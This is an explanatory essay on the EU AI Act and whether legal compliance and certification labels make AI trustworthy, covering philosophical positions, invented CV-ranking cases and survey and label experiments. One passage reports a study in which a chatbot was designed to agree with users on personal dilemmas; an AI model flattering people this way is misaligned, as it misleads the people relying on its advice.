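In a 2021 response to the Commission's draft, Nathalie Smuha and colleagues asked what the law must be like for compliance with it to be a good reason to trust an AI system. They developed a concept of "legally trustworthy AI" based on fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. On their account, the law must treat rights as more than interests to trade against others, assign responsibility for harm properly, provide effective enforcement, and give the public transparency and a right to participate.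 They thought the draft fell short on all three foundations. One of their complaints, which Laux and colleagues repeat, was that it let providers with a commercial interest decide which risks were acceptable.

This position is stronger than the simple one because it explains how a system could obey the law and still fail even the legal part of trustworthiness. It also makes the answer depend on details that can change. The rights to complain and to an explanation brought the Act closer to what Smuha and colleagues wanted, though the sixteen-month delay for recruitment tools set some people back, at least for a time.

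Treating the law as a minimum does not settle who decides what providers should do beyond it. If the provider decides, it can pick whichever ethical code suits its product. Laux and colleagues call this "framework shopping" and see it as a reason to have a law. The software company might adopt a demanding code on energy use and ignore the participation of applicants. Article 95 does not prevent this, since companies can draw up the codes themselves and choose whether to join.

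### Whether a machine can be trustworthy at all

So far everyone has assumed that an AI system is the kind of thing that could deserve trust. Several philosophers think this is a mistake. A simple version of their argument is:

1. To trust is more than to rely. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed.
2. Only a being that has intentions, or that others can hold responsible, can betray anyone.
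3. AI systems have no intentions of this kind, and nobody can hold them responsible.
4. So AI systems can be reliable or unreliable, but not trustworthy or untrustworthy.

The first premise is close to the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust as accepting that another person could show ill will while not expecting it. Someone whose alarm clock fails is annoyed, but she may feel let down in a different way if a friend forgets a promise to wake her. The ethicist Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI meets neither the emotional nor the moral conditions for trust, and that the accounts of trust it could satisfy are really accounts of reliance. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, said more bluntly in 2019 that only people can be trustworthy, not machines, and that "trustworthy AI" is a marketing story. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and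 Technological Reliability*, by Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, examines the same distinction in relation to the Act.

One reply is that trust does not require goodwill. For the philosopher Katherine Hawley, trusting a friend to do something means thinking she is committed to doing it and counting on her to follow through. Ferrario applies this account to AI systems, arguing that a system's commitments, for example to accuracy or fairness, appear in its documentation, and that the system deserves trust if it meets them.

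The ranking tool, however, has not committed itself to anything. The software company declared an accuracy of 82.5%, and if the figure drops to 70% and the company does nothing, the company, not the tool, has broken a commitment. Ho and Caals cite Hawley for the opposite view, that what people really expect of non-human entities is reliability. Ferrario's version is a sensible way to check a product against its maker's promises, but it does not show that the product itself can betray anyone.

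Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp reply that an AI system can have obligations that come from its function rather than from promises. They argue that things with functions are subject to norms. A heart is supposed to pump blood, for example, and one that doesn't is defective. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to fulfil the obligations its function gives it. This fits ordinary speech, in which people call a ladder or a map trustworthy. It also makes trustworthiness a matter of degree and ties it to a particular task.

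But a function can be bad. If an employer secretly orders a hiring tool to exclude women of childbearing age, and the tool always does so, it fulfils its function. Simion and Kelp can correctly say that it is trustworthy at excluding these women, but an applicant needs to know whether she would accept that function. The Act's concept of intended purpose has the same limitation, because the provider chooses the purpose.

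A third reply is to look for trustworthiness in organisations. Ho and Caals describe a healthcare facility with complete, up-to-date protocols. A patient might consider it reliable and still not trust it, because she doubts that the staff care about patients or will follow the protocols faithfully. So trust in an organisation is more than reliance on it, even though an organisation is not a person. Similarly, the software company's quality management system could be in perfect order while its managers look for ways around it.

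If Ryan and Metzinger are correct, the applicant can stop asking whether the AI is trustworthy and ask instead whether the tool is reliable for someone like her and whether the people behind it deserve trust. Compliance is relevant to both questions, since the test reports are evidence about the tool and the way a company reports its own incidents is evidence about the company. *Keep Trusting*, a paper on trust in AI systems, points out that there is still no consensus on what makes such a system trustworthy. The applicant's two new questions are easier to answer, and a company that did well on one could not claim on that basis to have done well on the other.

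### Displaced trust

In *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), a short essay published by The Digital Constitutionalist, the lawyer Mehmet Unver argues that the Act substitutes compliance for trust. The essay also appears in Bogucki, Fedorczyk and colleagues' collection *Technology and (Dis)Trust* (2025). Unver adopts an account in which trust between people depends on competence, benevolence and integrity. The Act turns trustworthiness into a list of duties and leaves experts to confirm that providers have met them. People who remain uneasy have little say. Unver calls the result a "trust gap" between systems designed to be trusted and systems that people do trust, and proposes citizens' panels, participatory risk assessment, and a role for civil society in standards and certification as remedies.

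Unver overstates the case in saying that the Act makes no direct reference to trust. Ho and Caals found "trustworthy" and related words in it more than 20 times, although many of these are simply "trustworthy" and one refers to "trustful" cooperation between authorities. Unver is right that the Act sets no goal for how far the public should trust AI.

The comparison with platform law is less successful. Unver thinks the EU's Digital Services Act does more for the relationship between platforms and users, and compares its duties to those of a fiduciary, someone such as a lawyer who must act in a client's interest. But Unver's examples of these duties are risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports, which are much like the AI Act's own procedures. If platforms can show care for users through such procedures under one law, it is hard to see why the procedures must displace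 trust under the other.

Unver (2025) revisits fiduciary duties at greater length in *From Information Fiduciaries to AI*. *Beyond Digital Pessimism*, an article on EU digital law, also proposes duties such as loyalty and confidentiality, arguing that preventing harm is not enough to build trust. Confidentiality would suit the ranking tool well. Loyalty is harder because the retailer pays for the tool, and the software company can't promote the interests of 2,000 applicants competing for the same jobs. It can treat them fairly, as equality law and the Act already require.

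Chiara Toscano, in the same collection, in effect answers Unver by arguing that the EU should build distrust of providers into the law, through audits, technical standards and human oversight, so that people can trust AI without trusting blindly. On this view, the Act's procedures make trust between strangers possible. The applicant doesn't have to believe that the software company is benevolent if an authority will catch it when it isn't. Toscano leaves open whether this would work outside Europe. Within Europe, it would work only if the law were actually based on distrust of providers, which is hard to reconcile with letting them assess themselves.

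Artur Bogucki's contribution offers some evidence for Unver's side. It draws on interviews with developers, researchers and banking partners in a pilot project in which AI helps loan officers decide on credit. Bogucki concludes that trust comes from an exchange in which the officer questions a recommendation and the system justifies or adjusts it, not from compliance or transparency alone. This is plausible for people who work with a system every day. But the interviews did not include loan applicants, who usually see only the result, so the findings can't show what would give them reason to trust the bank.

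A trust gap can also be justified, since people are right to distrust a bad tool. When they distrust a good one for no good reason, better information may help. Unver's remedies best fit a third situation, where people have no complaint about a system's accuracy but object that nobody asked them whether to use it.

### Whether law can create trust

Many governments share the Commission's hope that rules will lead people to trust AI. *Regulating for trust* (Tamò-Larrieux, Guitton and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same premise behind a US executive order and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, and asks whether law can establish trust.

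If a law makes AI systems better and people notice, they have more reason to trust those systems and may do so. But the law may not improve the systems, or people may not notice. Laux and colleagues recount that Britain once required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, hoping that openness would reassure the public. The reports seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. People who learn about something they object to may be right to trust less, so this does not make the reports a mistake.

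Distrust can also lead to regulation. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer studied how rules emerged for AI, aviation, genetically modified organisms, disinformation and self-checkouts. They found that distrust went together with politicisation, which commonly leads to regulation, and they think distrust probably helped cause the EU's rules on AI. If so, a heavily regulated technology may be one that people already distrusted, and low trust in it would be poor evidence that the rules had failed.

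A law can also try to create trust by giving people rights they can use. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and Trust*, an article on healthcare, proposes a bill of rights for AI. A good start for the job applicant would be a right to see error rates for people like her. Seeing them might lower her trust, but she would have a better basis for deciding how much to trust the system.

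### Two difficult cases

The positions differ most clearly on systems that are lawful or reliable but not both. In the first invented case, the software company discovers that its tool overlooks 60% of suitable applicants whose CVs lack job titles, compared with 27.5% of suitable applicants overall. Such CVs are rare, and the engineers can find no feasible fix. The company judges the remaining risk acceptable, describes the weakness in the instructions and tells recruiters to read these CVs separately. An authority examines the file and agrees that the tool complies.

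A woman who spent fifteen years working in her family's shop has no job titles on her CV. She can apply online, where the tool will rank her, or hand her CV to the shop manager, who reads every one. She finds the instructions in the EU database but doesn't know whether the retailer's recruiters follow them, so she has good reason not to rely on the tool and goes to the shop.

In the second case, a university tests a rival tool three times on large, fresh samples of applications, and each time the tool overlooks only 5% of suitable men and 5% of suitable women. The tool's two founders did the work that the Act requires but kept no proper records. They have no technical file, have signed no declaration and have not registered the tool, so they are selling it unlawfully.

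| Position | Lawful tool, applicant without job titles | Accurate tool without paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance guarantees trustworthiness | The tool is trustworthy and she is mistaken | No verdict, because the argument covers only compliant systems |
| Ho and Caals | The arrangements worked, because they warned her | The usual signs are missing, so most people have no basis for trust |
| Laux and colleagues | Experts accepted the risk, which doesn't settle whether she should | Accuracy is not enough without continuing accountability |
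| The law is a minimum | Lawful, but perhaps not robust or ethical enough | Not trustworthy, because it is not lawful |
| Only people and institutions can be trustworthy | The tool is unreliable for her, but the company was honest | The tool is reliable, but the founders are careless about the law |
| Simion and Kelp | Untrustworthy at ranking CVs like hers | Trustworthy at ranking CVs |
| Unver | Experts approved a risk without consulting people like her | People may trust it, but the public has no oversight of it |

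The first case refutes the view that compliance guarantees trustworthiness. Its defenders would have to tell the woman to rely on a tool that will probably overlook her. The case doesn't refute the weaker view, that a lawful system is probably trustworthy, because she knows something about her own CV that most applicants don't know about theirs. Ho and Caals can even count her decision as a success. But their account requires her to have found the instructions, and few applicants will search an EU database before applying for a job in a shop.

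Both Unver and Laux and colleagues can explain what went wrong before the sale. If the company had consulted people who had worked in family businesses, it might have found the problem sooner or decided that 60% was too high. Consultation would not have made the tool better at reading her CV, so she would still have had to go to the shop.

The second case is awkward for anyone who makes lawfulness a condition of trustworthiness. On that view, the tool becomes trustworthy on the day the founders write up their records and sign the declaration, although the software has not changed. A defender can answer that founders who neglect one legal duty may neglect others, and that without records nobody can check the next version. Both points are good reasons for caution about the founders and future versions, but neither gives a retailer reason to doubt the results that the university has already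 published.

Judging the tool and its makers separately gives the most sensible verdict in both cases, and it does not require deciding whether machines can be trustworthy. Authorities must proceed in a similar way. Article 82 lets them act against the first tool if they later conclude that it presents a risk, even though it complies. Article 83 covers formal failings, such as a missing declaration or technical file, which the founders could correct without changing the tool's code. An authority first orders the provider to correct such failings, and restricts or withdraws the system only if the provider does not.

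## Whether regulation and labels change how far people trust AI

The European Commission's case for the Act assumes that rules will make AI systems more trustworthy, that people will notice and trust AI more as a result, and that this trust will lead them to use it more. If any of these steps fails, the Act could still protect people, but it might not increase the use of AI.

No study has tested this chain on the Act's high-risk rules, because those rules do not apply yet. Researchers have tested individual links in it, mostly with fictional products and with labels other than the CE mark.

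### Whether rules improve products

Evidence on the first link comes from other markets, and *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of it. Prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers towards the better ones. Public report cards also changed how healthcare providers behaved, but some responded by becoming choosier about their patients.

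The public can see from those schemes how well each provider does. The CE mark looks the same on a ranking tool that barely meets the requirements and on one that far exceeds them, so it gives the software company no commercial reason to do more than the minimum.

### What surveys can show

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, before any of the Act's duties applied. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was needed. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 43% considered current regulation adequate.

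A survey taken at one time can show that trust in AI and confidence in the rules go together, but not that better rules would raise trust. People who already trust AI may assume that the rules are adequate without knowing what they are. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) investigates whether trust affects what people think of regulation. Something else may also affect both attitudes. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, people who are familiar with AI, or who trust other people more, also tend to trust AI more.

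The survey by Gillespie and colleagues also raises doubts about the last link, from trust to use. The New Times reports that 66% of people used AI regularly, so at least 20% used it without being willing to trust it, though lack of trust may still keep others away. The applicant's trust hardly affects whether the CV-ranking tool is used, because the retailer decides whether to buy it.

### Experiments with certification labels

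An experiment can show cause and effect if researchers assign the label at random, but an early and much-cited study, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), did not do this. It asked 302 Swiss residents how much they would trust AI in one high-stakes situation, such as hiring, and one low-stakes situation, such as choosing music. It then introduced a real Swiss label, which outside auditors award for meeting 35 criteria, and asked the same people to rate the systems again with the label.

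With a label, average trust on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 49 to 58 in the high-stakes situations and from 67 to 73 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 and 5 points respectively. The study had no control group, so part of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find. People still trusted the labelled high-stakes systems less than the unlabelled low-stakes ones.

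*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a pre-registered online study, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, although trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This is a problem for the ranking tool because its CE mark comes from its own maker.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments for recruitment. Participants imagined applying for a job through a fictional system called MyJob, which would decide whether to invite them to an interview. In the first experiment, with 128 people, a label for trustworthy AI raised trust in the system's competence by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a plain label raised it by 2.1 points, and a label that listed the expert group's seven requirements raised it by 2.6.

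Both samples were volunteers reached through social media and direct messages. The third experiment used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population. There, the label with the seven requirements made a difference of only 0.8 points, which is probably a better guide to its effect on the public. The label worked about as well for recruitment as for music recommendations.

Each participant in the third experiment rated two systems. One group saw a label on one of them, and the other group saw no labels.

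| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Group that saw a label | Group that saw no label |
|---|---|---|
| Competence of the system that could carry a label | 5.06 | 4.27 |
| Competence of the system that never had one | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Intention to use the system that could carry a label | 4.04 | 3.40 |
| Intention to use the system that never had one | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label helped one system and harmed the other, although nothing else about the second system differed between the groups. The researchers told participants when a system had "not received a certification label", so some of the 0.8-point difference may be a penalty for lacking one. Outside the laboratory, few sellers would volunteer that their system has no label.

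Makers of exempt products, such as the CV converter, have reason to worry about this effect. An employer who sees the CE mark on the ranking tool but not on the converter could easily conclude that the converter is more dangerous.

A label with several levels might reduce this confusion. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 German speakers fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green light for how well they met the seven requirements. Trust rose with each level, and people rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, had found the same pattern with 102 people and data security labels. The CE mark has no red or yellow version, so it cannot warn people about a weak product.

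Researchers have used the idea of a "trust tipping point" to try to explain why some labels work and others don't. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes it as a threshold of trustworthiness above which labels add nothing. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect at both extremes. The difference matters for very untrustworthy systems, because on the first account a label could still make people trust them more.

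### Whether people notice the CE mark

None of these experiments used the CE mark. The closest evidence comes from *Autonomous artificial intelligence in pediatric radiology*, a survey of 97 users of BoneXpert, which estimates the age of children's bones from X-rays. Asked what made them trust AI, 48% chose regulatory clearance, meaning the CE mark, and 71% chose clinical data and published research. The respondents were specialists who already used the product, and their answers don't show that the mark persuaded any of them.

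An applicant never sees the interface that carries the ranking tool's digital mark, so she would learn of the mark only if she looked the tool up or the retailer told her. Someone who notices the mark may doubt it. In *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 people about seals on websites, scepticism towards a seal made people mistrust the provider more and feel less protected. A retailer might react the same way if it learned that the software company had awarded itself the mark.

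### Healthcare and public administration

The evidence about official approval is better in healthcare, because patients already know such approval from medicines and devices. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 US adults about hypothetical situations. People were more likely to trust and choose medical AI if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it, or if a national or local body had certified it. Better performance, representative data and the presence of a clinician also made both more likely.

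*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment, measured trust in an AI device separately from intention to use it. Telling people that a regulator had approved the device multiplied the odds that they would intend to use it by 1.73. If half would have intended to use it without that information, the share would rise to about 63%. Approval did not clearly make people more likely to say they would trust the device's results, but expert endorsement and high performance did.

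Approval also reduced the odds of wanting a second opinion by 37%, whereas high performance had no clear effect. Skipping a second opinion saves time if the device is accurate, but otherwise removes a check that might have caught its mistakes.

People who saw prototype labels in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* often found regulatory approval reassuring, but they still wanted someone to explain the risk of false results and wanted their clinicians involved.

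There is much less evidence on public administration. None of the label experiments described here involved a benefits office or a tax authority. Asking people whether they are willing to use a system would also make less sense there, because someone who claims a benefit usually can't take the claim to another office.

### Whether trust follows quality

The label experiments can't show whether people trusted the right systems. MyJob does not exist, so it has no accuracy to compare with people's trust, and Pfeuffer assigned the coloured lights at random. Participants had little other information, so it was reasonable for them to follow the label, but they would have followed it just as readily if the certifier had been careless.

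Erlei and colleagues did vary the quality of the AI systems. They gave 330 people 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Some participants saw a score for each system's accuracy in testing, but a third of the poor systems also had a high score, much as a real product can do well on a benchmark and badly in use.

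Seeing the scores helped people avoid poor systems but did not make them use AI more often. When three of the ten systems were poor, they earned the equivalent of 1.2 more correct answers in every ten decisions, and when six were poor, 0.8 more. When nine were poor, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, because three of the four systems with high scores were poor.

These scores mostly succeeded in improving decisions but failed to increase use. The Act aims to do both, but the aims can conflict because an accurate score will sometimes lead a retailer not to use a tool. Even people who knew exactly which systems were good handed over only 58% of their decisions, so good information can still leave people relying on AI too little.

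Experience does not always correct mistaken trust. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only when someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Recruiters get little such feedback about the suitable applicants whom the ranking tool overlooks, since they rarely find out about them.

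Warnings may not help much either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to agree with them. A warning about this tendency lowered trust in the chatbot's performance very slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and had limited effect on how far people followed its advice. A plain notice that they were talking to AI, similar to what Article 50 requires, made no measurable difference to their opinion of the chatbot.

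### An invented example of miscalibration

Trust is miscalibrated when it is higher or lower than a system deserves. In an invented example, 100 retailers must choose between two ranking tools. Tool A carries the CE mark. Tool B, an older version of a rival product, lawfully has no mark because it was first sold in November 2027.

| | Tool A, with the mark | Tool B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications it classifies correctly | 70% | 90% |
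| Retailers' estimate before they hear of the mark | 75% | 75% |
| Retailers' estimate afterwards | 85% | 70% |
| Retailers choosing it before | 50 | 50 |
| Retailers choosing it afterwards | 80 | 20 |

The retailers' average estimate rises from 75% to 77.5%, so researchers surveying them would report that the mark had increased trust. But if each retailer receives 1,000 applications, wrong classifications rise from 20,000 to 26,000, because the mark has led retailers to trust the worse tool more and the better tool less.

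If Tool B had the mark instead and retailers reacted the same way, errors would fall to 14,000. If both tools had it, retailers would probably rate both at 85% and divide equally between them again. Trust would then be higher than in either of the other cases, but errors would stay at 20,000. A rise in trust therefore does not show whether the mark has helped unless someone also measures how well the tools work.

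### How researchers could test the Act

An experiment could give recruiters several real tools of known accuracy, assign the CE mark to tools at random, and tell half the recruiters that each provider had assessed its own product. Researchers would count how often the recruiters overruled each tool and check whether they did so more often when the tool was wrong. The researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which marks were genuine.

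The Act's timetable also allows a comparison outside the laboratory. The duties for recruitment tools start eight months before those for AI in regulated products such as lifts. If trust in recruitment tools rose during those months while trust in the AI in lifts did not, the rules would be a plausible cause, though news about either product could also explain the difference. Researchers would need to start measuring trust before December 2027.
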